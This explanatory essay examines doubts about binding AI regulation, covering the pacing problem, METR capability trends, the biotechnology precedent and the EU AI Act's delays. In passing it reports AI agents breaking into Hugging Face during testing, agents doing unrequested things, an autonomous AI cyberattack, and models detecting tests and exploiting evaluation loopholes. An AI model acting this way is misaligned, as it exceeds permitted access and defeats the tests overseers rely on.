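# Why binding AI regulation is doubted: slow legislation, self-learning systems and the precedent of biotechnology

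## The argument and the terms it uses

Binding AI regulation means rules on artificial intelligence that a state or court can enforce with penalties. Many people doubt that such rules can control the most capable AI systems. They argue that legislatures take years to pass a law while developers release new systems every few months, and that even the developers cannot fully explain how those systems behave. The precedent usually cited is biotechnology, whose inventors developed a powerful and poorly understood technique in the 1970s before any law dealt with it.

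The dispute intensified in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while their developer, OpenAI, was testing them. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. Criminals were using agents too. According to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Google reported an attacker whose AI system found and exploited software flaws without human intervention.

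Six AI companies first signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Then, in November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported their plans for January 2027. A month later, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described the obstacle to those plans. The version carried by the broadcaster WPXI contrasted the "incremental pace of legislating" with how quickly AI had advanced, from being best known for simple research tasks and image generation two years earlier to solving complex, multi-step problems and writing code.

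Most Americans share the worry about speed. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the share who thought the pace was right as 27%. Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but 39% said that neither party could do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democratic Party more and 21% trusted the Republican Party more.

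### The four premises

The doubt about binding law rests on four premises, and people often run them together.

Legislation is slow. Congress gave the government power over railway prices more than half a century after the first public steam train, and took decades to regulate other technologies, according to The Boston Globe's *The US regulates cars, radio, and TV. When will it regulate AI?* (2023). Parekh reports that a British member of Parliament told the New York Times that governments think in years, not weeks or months. Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the law that should govern it.

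One argument against binding regulation is that AI systems keep changing, which would be a problem even if legislatures acted quickly. A statute has to describe what it covers, and that description may become outdated soon after the law passes. Dewey Murdick, who led a centre for security and emerging technology at Georgetown University, told The Boston Globe in 2023 that he had no idea where the field would be in two years.

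Neither lawmakers nor developers understand AI systems well enough. Lawmakers struggle partly because AI has no close precedent from which to borrow rules. Television was a young industry when Congress created the Federal Communications Commission in 1934, but the commission could regulate it with rules adapted from radio and telephones. Developers struggle to understand the models themselves. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for developers, said in the report carried by WPXI that it was "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. It says policymakers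 face an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Those who doubt binding AI regulation cite biotechnology as a precedent, but its lesson is disputed. Some say it proves that scientists can govern themselves, since molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for their own experiments. Others point to the laws and licensing agencies that later covered biological products, and want the same for AI. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, supports an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States.

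A person can accept some of these premises without the others. For example, someone might agree that Congress is slow and still think that developers understand their models well enough to obey a rule about them.

### Training and the senses of "self-learning"

Many arguments that AI systems change faster than the law can depend on the term "self-learning", which has at least three meanings. These meanings are easier to tell apart once the reader knows how developers make a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and agents.

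A language model is a program that contains a very large set of numbers, its weights. In the initial training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the program. At each point the program computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training software compares that forecast with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is

L = −log p(actual next token | preceding text).

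If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms); at 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. The software then shifts every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After an enormous number of such steps the weights produce fluent text, along with a good deal of factual knowledge and skill that nobody entered by hand.

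In post-training, which follows the initial training, the developer adjusts the same weights further, for instance by training the model on examples of good answers, or by scoring its attempts at a task and strengthening whatever led to high scores. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these techniques gives the model more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers, without changing its weights.

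In the broadest sense, a self-learning system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data, which includes every current language model. A model's developers choose the data, the scoring and the size of the model, but they do not write a rule for each response, and they cannot look up the line of code that produced a particular answer. This sense of the term matters most to the premise about understanding.

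A narrower sense covers systems that keep learning while people use them. A simple example is a spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message as junk. It may behave differently in June from how it did when an inspector examined it in January, although nobody decided to change it. Language models mostly do not work this way, because their weights usually stay fixed after release until the developer updates them. When a chatbot seems to learn during a conversation or remember a user from last week, the software is usually feeding earlier text back to the model as input. Large changes in a commercial chatbot generally happen because a company decides to retrain or replace the model.

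The word can also refer to systems that help to build their successors. AI models now write part of the code that companies use to develop new models, and the companies' systems were doing more of this work autonomously by December 2026, according to an account that WPXI carried. This need not change the existing model's weights, but it may change how soon the next model arrives. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate, or, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically.

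### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Some enzymes cut the DNA at chosen places and others join the fragments. A bacterium that takes up the result copies it each time it divides. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his group at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg had planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He put the experiment off after other biologists objected that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people and spread tumour-causing genes. A year later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed a fairly easy way to splice genes into bacteria and have them copied, which many laboratories could use. Nobody knew how likely an accident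 was, and a living organism, unlike a chemical spill, can multiply after it escapes. The alarm came from the people who had invented the method, before any injury was known, which is a large part of why the case comes up so often now that the heads of AI companies warn about their own products.

### Binding law, soft law and self-governance

Binding law, or hard law, consists of rules that a state or court can enforce with penalties, such as statutes, regulations and licence conditions. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is an example because authorities can fine a company that breaks it.

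Soft law covers guidelines, codes, standards and pledges that set expectations but that no one can enforce directly in court. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals require researchers to show that they have followed agreed standards before they publish. Scientists who ignore the standards break no law, but they lose access to the journals their careers depend on. Much soft law lacks such a sanction. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to make sure that the programme delivered what it promised.

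Self-governance means that developers or scientists write rules for themselves and apply them. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as they build more capable models. A company also decides whether it has kept to its own plan, unless it invites someone else to check.

Self-governance is largely a part of soft law, and people often equate the two. Marchant warns against this because governments write soft law too. Governments had set up more of the soft-law programmes in his collection than any other type of body, and more than a dozen have issued guidelines for self-driving vehicles. Soft law can also gain legal force. A court may hold a company liable for damage because it ignored principles its industry had accepted, and a legislature can make a voluntary practice mandatory, as a few jurisdictions have begun to do with AI risk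 management.

### What people conclude

People who accept some or all of the premises draw three different conclusions: do not legislate, legislate differently, or slow the technology down.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, thinks Congress should let the companies set the pace. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he called on the leaders of AI laboratories to regulate themselves and rejected a moratorium (an agreed or ordered halt to a kind of work until some condition is met). He said the United States would lose its edge to China. McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026) reports that Trump has also said regulation could slow the country in that race. Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed the September accord as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility"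 for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The argument about China is separate from the four premises, because it would count against regulation even if Congress were quick and every model transparent.

Marchant's case starts from the pacing problem. In his Carnegie Council essay, he argues that it is neither reasonable nor responsible to wait for legislation. He prefers soft law because governments and industries can try it out, see what works and abandon the rest. He does not oppose binding law in principle, and he lists the lack of direct enforcement as soft law's great disadvantage. Like Johnson, he is reluctant to make a statute the main instrument now.

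Those who want to legislate differently try to write laws that can survive changes in the technology. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, along with independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Congress would pass the duty once, and the agency could revise the technical details without a new vote. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has instead drafted a liability bill that would let people sue a developer whose system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. Such a rule does not need to describe the model, because liability depends on the harm and the conduct that caused it. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats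 are ready to write them*, argues that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver such protections. El-Sayed's proposed agency, modeled on the FDA, and the audit requirement that Purser's institute supports are proposals of the same kind.

The remaining group wants to slow or stop the technology rather than redesign the law. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, accepts that Congress moves slowly and believes that a pause would give it enough time to write good legislation, according to WPXI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont goes further and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Support for restrictions crosses party lines. WYSO reported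 that Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, also called for them at an event where Sanders spoke. Some heads of AI companies also want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Basu describes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slower frontier development. Amodei signed the White House accord and called it only "a start".

Several politicians hold more than one of these positions. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats in the minority, called in September for Congress to act immediately to slow things down. MeriTalk reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence, all from the first day of the new Congress. Companies could agree to a pause among themselves without a statute, but the ban that Sanders proposes would be binding law that Congress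 would have to pass.

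## Why legislation is expected to fall behind technology

### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea that governments struggle to control new technologies is older than today's AI industry. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, few people use it, so it is easy to change, but nobody can predict its social consequences well enough to know what to change. This is the information problem. The power problem comes later, when the consequences are visible but firms, workers and customers depend on the technology. By then, Collingridge wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted by Adam Thierer on the Technology Liberation Front blog in 2018).

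AI fits this description fairly well. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. A government that wanted to restrict chatbots would have met less resistance before their general release, but it would have had to guess which uses would cause trouble. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that many of generative AI's risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

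In later work, Collingridge recommended "intelligent trial and error", which means keeping designs flexible, introducing changes in small steps, and learning quickly while mistakes still do little damage. He did not conclude that governments should forbid a technology until its makers prove it safe.

Thierer regards the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem, with more emphasis on how society comes to depend on a technology. But the two seem distinct, because a legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem and would still lack information about a technology that hardly anyone had used.

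### The pacing problem

Larry Downes stated the best-known version of the pacing problem in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." With exponential growth, a quantity that starts at one and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, while with incremental growth of one unit a year it reaches only 11. Downes mostly welcomed the gap because he thought it left innovators free.

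A weakness of his comparison is that law has no unit of measurement comparable to the number of transistors on a chip. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) objects that the familiar picture of a race between law and technology treats both as objects at measurable stages of progress, and that writers rarely explain why this is appropriate. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study science and society, have criticised a similar picture under the name "law lag".

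Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that many statutes assume technology will stand still, and that legal institutions are also becoming slower. Legislatures tend to act shortly after a crisis and may not return to the subject for decades. American agencies have to complete more and more analysis before they issue a rule, partly so that the rule will survive a challenge in court. Courts are also slow. In the Microsoft antitrust case, the appeals court noted that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which it considered an eternity in the computer industry.

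Marchant saw two remedies, which were to slow the technology down or help the legal system adapt faster. Based on history, he thought a slowdown was highly unlikely for technologies with great economic or military value, so he concentrated on making law more adaptable. Current proposals to pause frontier AI depend on his being wrong about this. He also accepted that law should sometimes lag, since stable rules let people plan and early rules can commit an industry to an inferior design.

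### How much changes while a law passes

A simple calculation shows why the pacing problem worries people who follow AI. Suppose that some measurable capability doubles every d months, and that a law takes L months from proposal to entry into force. The capability goes through L/d doublings in that time, so it grows by a factor of

g = 2^(L/d).

The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. In that time, an AI capability that doubles every seven months would grow about 48-fold, and one that doubles every four months would grow about 860-fold.

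Because L and d are in the exponent, moderate changes to either have large effects on g. Halving L reduces g to its square root, so a legislature that finished in 19.5 months would face growth of about 7-fold instead of 48-fold, or 29-fold instead of 860-fold. Doubling d has the same effect, so Marchant's two remedies are interchangeable in this model. But a legislature would need to pass its law within d months to finish before the capability has doubled once, which is very fast for a major statute.

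The doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. METR first times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, or asks experts to estimate the time where it has no reliable measurement. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

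p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. It estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 from 2023 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025, an increase of about 90-fold in less than three years. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the calculation includes.

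| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over 39 months | Growth over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original estimate | 7 months | 48-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, recalculated | 131 days | about 530-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, recalculated | 89 days | about 10,000-fold | 17-fold |

Estimates of growth over the same 39-month legislative process differ by a factor of about 200. Some of the difference may reflect a real acceleration, but the choice of tasks also matters. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point on it. This is sensible, but small differences in the slope cause these forecasts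 to diverge so widely.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four halfway through a 39-month legislative process, total growth would be about 200-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one possible cause of such a change, AI-assisted research. According to the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other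 inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

### Why a longer horizon is not an equal rise in danger

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks that a model can complete, so the table does not forecast that AI will become 48 or 10,000 times more dangerous while a legislature debates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is also not the length of time for which a model can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

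The measure also uses a low standard of reliability. In a METR note on its limitations (2026), one of the main researchers behind the original paper pointed out that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. He added that doubling the horizon does not double the work AI can take over. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

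Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and usually a result that software can score. Naam compared METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. He calculated that models succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and on tasks of about nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that extrapolate the trend gave task lengths more than 30 times longer. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% when agents monitored training runs but only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models.

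METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. It reports that progress on tasks with checkable answers remains exponential. Models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

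Danger also depends on other factors, such as who can use a system, its safeguards and how well its potential victims can defend themselves. A fraudster who wants a fake photograph does not need a model that can complete a day's work. Time horizon is more closely tied to danger in cybersecurity, because METR's tasks resemble some of what an attacker does. Even there, danger may not rise in proportion to the time horizon. A model might be nearly useless to an attacker until a modest improvement lets it complete every stage of a break-in.

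### When a rule becomes outdated

Rapid growth in a capability makes a rule outdated only if its content depends on that capability or on something that changes with it. Suppose a legislature passes two rules on the same day. One requires developers to report any incident in which their system causes serious harm. The other requires them to get a licence before using any training technique on a list.

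The time horizon then grows 48-fold. The reporting duty still applies, because harm triggers it and harm is defined without reference to what the model can do. The list is likely to be out of date, because developers may have abandoned some of the techniques on it and adopted others that did not exist when the legislature wrote it. The licence would then burden people who use old methods and miss those who use new ones.

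Marchant uses air pollution law as an example of a static law. In 1990 Congress imposed requirements on American states that became stricter the further their ozone levels exceeded the existing standard of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. But the law also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it. The requirements were still tied to the old standard and no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

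*Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time* argues that tech policy "does not have to move at the speed of tech", because it deals with the effects of technology on people. This is true of many rules, but a rule triggered by harm usually applies only after somebody has suffered it. To prevent an accident, a legislature generally has to describe in advance which systems need a licence, a test or a safeguard, and those descriptions become outdated. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed requirements for an emerging technology can fix early assumptions in law.

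A reporting duty can also fail because the agency receiving the reports has too few staff. If even a small share of the episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining in September 2026 counted as serious incidents, an agency with a few dozen staff might not be able to investigate them. More money and people could solve that problem without a new statute.

### Testing the theory on older technologies

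Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, offers a way to test how much of the trouble comes from speed. She distinguishes four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change: society may need a new law, people may be uncertain how an existing law applies, an existing law may cover too much or too little, or its original justification may have disappeared. She illustrates them with railways and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body.

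IVF and railways both created demand for new laws. Many people thought governments should regulate or prohibit IVF, and in 1893 Congress passed a railway safety act because trains posed new physical dangers. The argument that legislation falls behind technology is strongest in such cases, since a legislature normally has to act and harm can continue until it does.

New technology can also make it uncertain how existing law applies. Courts can settle such questions without a new statute, although they may take years. It was once unclear, for example, whether the law would treat an embryo in a laboratory as a person, as property or as something else, and whether a company that agreed with a landowner to run tracks across his land gained a lasting property right. AI agents raise similar questions. When an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone asking it to, as happened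 to Hugging Face, it may be unclear whether its developer has committed an offence that requires intent.

Some old rules had the wrong scope for new technology. In most places no criminal penalty applied to someone who "stole" an embryo, while at least one court held that a woman who used a donor's sperm had committed adultery. The law also required carriers to deliver goods to the customer's premises, which was impractical for railways. Lori Trahan's liability bill addresses a possible similar gap for AI systems.

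Finally, a rule may outlive its justification. Courts had presumed that a right to cross someone's land was a personal permission unless its holder owned property nearby, which made little sense when the holder was a railway company. Marchant gives a more recent example, the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists later learned that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and courts would not let agencies exempt trivial risks. Congress did not update the clause until 1996. The delay came mainly from Congress's failure to revisit an old statute, so slower technological change would not have prevented it.

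Bennett Moses concludes that claims about law losing a race with technology are exaggerated. Most existing law applies to new technology without confusion. Traffic rules did not need revision when cars got electric windows, and a Massachusetts court had little difficulty accepting a typed name at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. General-purpose AI may cause more legal problems than any of her examples, since people use it in so many fields, but much of the law in those fields will still apply.

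Bennett Moses also argues that better drafting is only a partial solution. Many lawyers recommend "technology-neutral" statutes, which avoid naming particular technologies. She says these statutes can treat existing technologies fairly but cannot guarantee good results for future ones, unless drafters make some laws so general that they lose much of their effect. She would rely on the whole legal system, including agencies, courts and law reform bodies, to keep adjusting the rules.

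*Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?* (Aspray and Doty, 2023), a primer for technical experts, sets out 12 arguments that technology outpaces policy, followed by four brief criticisms of that view and three longer ones. The 12 arguments concern particular weaknesses of policymaking, with the United States as the main example. They can show that American institutions are slow or poorly equipped, but they give less support to the claim that every legal system must fall behind every fast-moving technology.

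### The value of waiting

Will Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, accepts that legislation lags behind technology but denies that legislators should rush to catch up. He borrows the concept of a real option from finance. A company with the right, but not the obligation, to build a factory can wait to see whether demand appears. That right has value because the future is uncertain, and the company gives it up once it builds. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option, so they should count losing it as a drawback of a new rule.

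Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule would cost society 40 units. If a certain risk is real, which has a 50% chance, the rule would prevent 100 units of harm. Otherwise it would prevent none. The expected value of passing the rule now is 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10. If waiting a year would reveal whether the risk is real, lawmakers could pass the rule only if it was needed, and the expected value would be 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30, which is 20 more than passing it now.

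This result assumes that no harm occurs during the year and that the rule's cost does not rise. If the risk is real and H of the 100 units of harm occur before lawmakers act, the value of waiting falls to 30 − 0.5H. Once H exceeds 40, they would have done better to act immediately. Entrenchment also reduces the value of waiting, as Collingridge would have expected. If businesses come to depend on the technology and the rule costs C units after a year instead of 40, waiting is worth 0.5 × (100 − C), which is less than the value of acting now once C exceeds 80.

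For waiting to help, lawmakers also have to learn something in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues find that evidence about the risks of AI emerges slowly and is difficult to assess, so lawmakers may learn less in a year than Rinehart hopes. But they can still learn something. For example, OpenAI first published detailed data on its agents' success at real research tasks in September 2026, and legislators writing laws in 2023 had nothing comparable.

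Legislation also differs from a financial option in that a company can usually begin to exercise its option when it chooses, whereas a legislature that decides to act still has to pass a law. If it waits 12 months for evidence and then takes 39 months to legislate, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about 156-fold before the law applies, compared with about 48-fold if it starts legislating immediately.

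Rinehart replies that governments can act in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and points to existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls. These help most against familiar harms such as fraud or defective products, and less against a danger that no agency has authority to address. For risks to human survival, he argues that detection matters more than prevention. That argument lends some support to an early reporting law, which could improve detection and give lawmakers the evidence they are waiting for. OpenAI itself wants governments to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

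## How long AI laws have taken

The EU's AI Act entered into force 39 months after its proposal, but most companies had no duties under it yet. Its main duties for companies that sell AI for recruitment apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. Even when a law's duties apply, authorities may lack the power to fine companies or the staff to use that power.

A delay is evidence of the pacing problem only if slow procedure caused the delay. Drafting, consultation and negotiation take time even when everyone wants the law. In other cases, too few legislators support the bill, or a president or governor is ready to veto it, and a faster process would only make it fail sooner. The two causes are hard to separate completely because legislators often use long negotiations to build a majority. A rough test is whether the law would have passed much earlier if all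 its eventual supporters had backed it from the start.

### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. The Act bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated by its research service in October 2026.

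| Stage | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes the proposal | April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and Council sign the Act | June 2024 | 37 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| First eight bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can fine providers of those models | August 2026 | 63 |
| First harmonised standard appears | October 2026 | about 65 |
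| High-risk duties apply to sensitive uses | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| High-risk duties apply to regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The proposal dealt with systems built for specific purposes. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), it did not anticipate large language models such as ChatGPT and did not define general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, and negotiators were still arguing over the most capable ones in the last weeks of talks in December 2023.

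The EU's AI Act is good evidence for the pacing problem, since a description of AI written in 2021 had a large gap less than two years later. But the slow process also helped, because the bill was still open when ChatGPT appeared and legislators could add a chapter on the models underlying chatbots. If they had finished by the middle of 2022, the law would have had no rules for these models and the EU would have needed to amend it. The final dispute over the bill was also partly about whether to regulate the models at all. Verfassungsblog reported that companies had lobbied to keep them out of the Act.

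Parliament and the Council wrote the 24 months between entry into force and the first possible fine for a model provider into the Act, so the delay did not result from slow procedure. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, points out that the duties on general-purpose models began a year before the Commission could investigate a breach, order a correction or impose a fine. This delay is a serious drawback if capabilities grow exponentially. If they double every seven months, the 48-fold growth before entry into force becomes 512-fold by the first possible fine.

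Some high-risk systems may remain exempt from the duties even longer. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

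In November 2025, before the Act's high-risk duties had begun, the Commission proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026 and its final position on 16 June. The Council agreed on 29 June, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for sensitive uses were due to begin. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for regulated products by 12 months.

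The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) opens with recitals, paragraphs that explain the law. In them, Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons for the postponement. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the duties.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard, written at the EU's request, that firms can follow to show they comply with EU law. For example, the Act requires a company to have a quality management system, and a standard details what that system should contain. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act passed. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about 41 months after the request. The European Parliament says the others were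 still in development at that point, and that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities, according to Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies (Euronews, 2025). Without those authorities, the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems cannot get official status under the Act. Ireland passed the statute establishing its central AI authority only in 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

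These are the clearest procedural failures in the Act's history. A majority had already passed the law, and the EU still could not get everything ready in time. The postponement happened because standards bodies and governments fell behind a timetable they had known about for at least a year, not because AI had changed. They might have been just as late with a technology that changes more slowly.

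The postponement was also partly a political choice. A company can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard, but it then lacks the legal presumption of compliance. In the recitals, Parliament and the Council argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the Omnibus also cited simplification and European competitiveness. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time. If she is right, the same objections will return in 2027, even if every standard is ready.

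The standards may not all be ready in time. The Legal 500 notes that the legislators chose fixed dates for the duties to apply, rather than tying them to the publication of standards. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to let the duties apply without them or pass another postponement.

The EU could probably pass another AI law quickly. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the original AI Act under the same ordinary legislative procedure. The Omnibus was much smaller and had a deadline, but the comparison suggests that the size of the original Act, and the disagreements over it, caused much of the delay that people attribute to the EU's procedure.

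### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its main powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

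The staff is small for this task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit has 36 people. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts would support the AI Office and national authorities. In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council told the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Better staffing depends mostly on the EU's budget and on whether the office can recruit experts.

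The office used its powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests dealt with safety, security and outside evaluation of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Such requests come before any formal proceedings.

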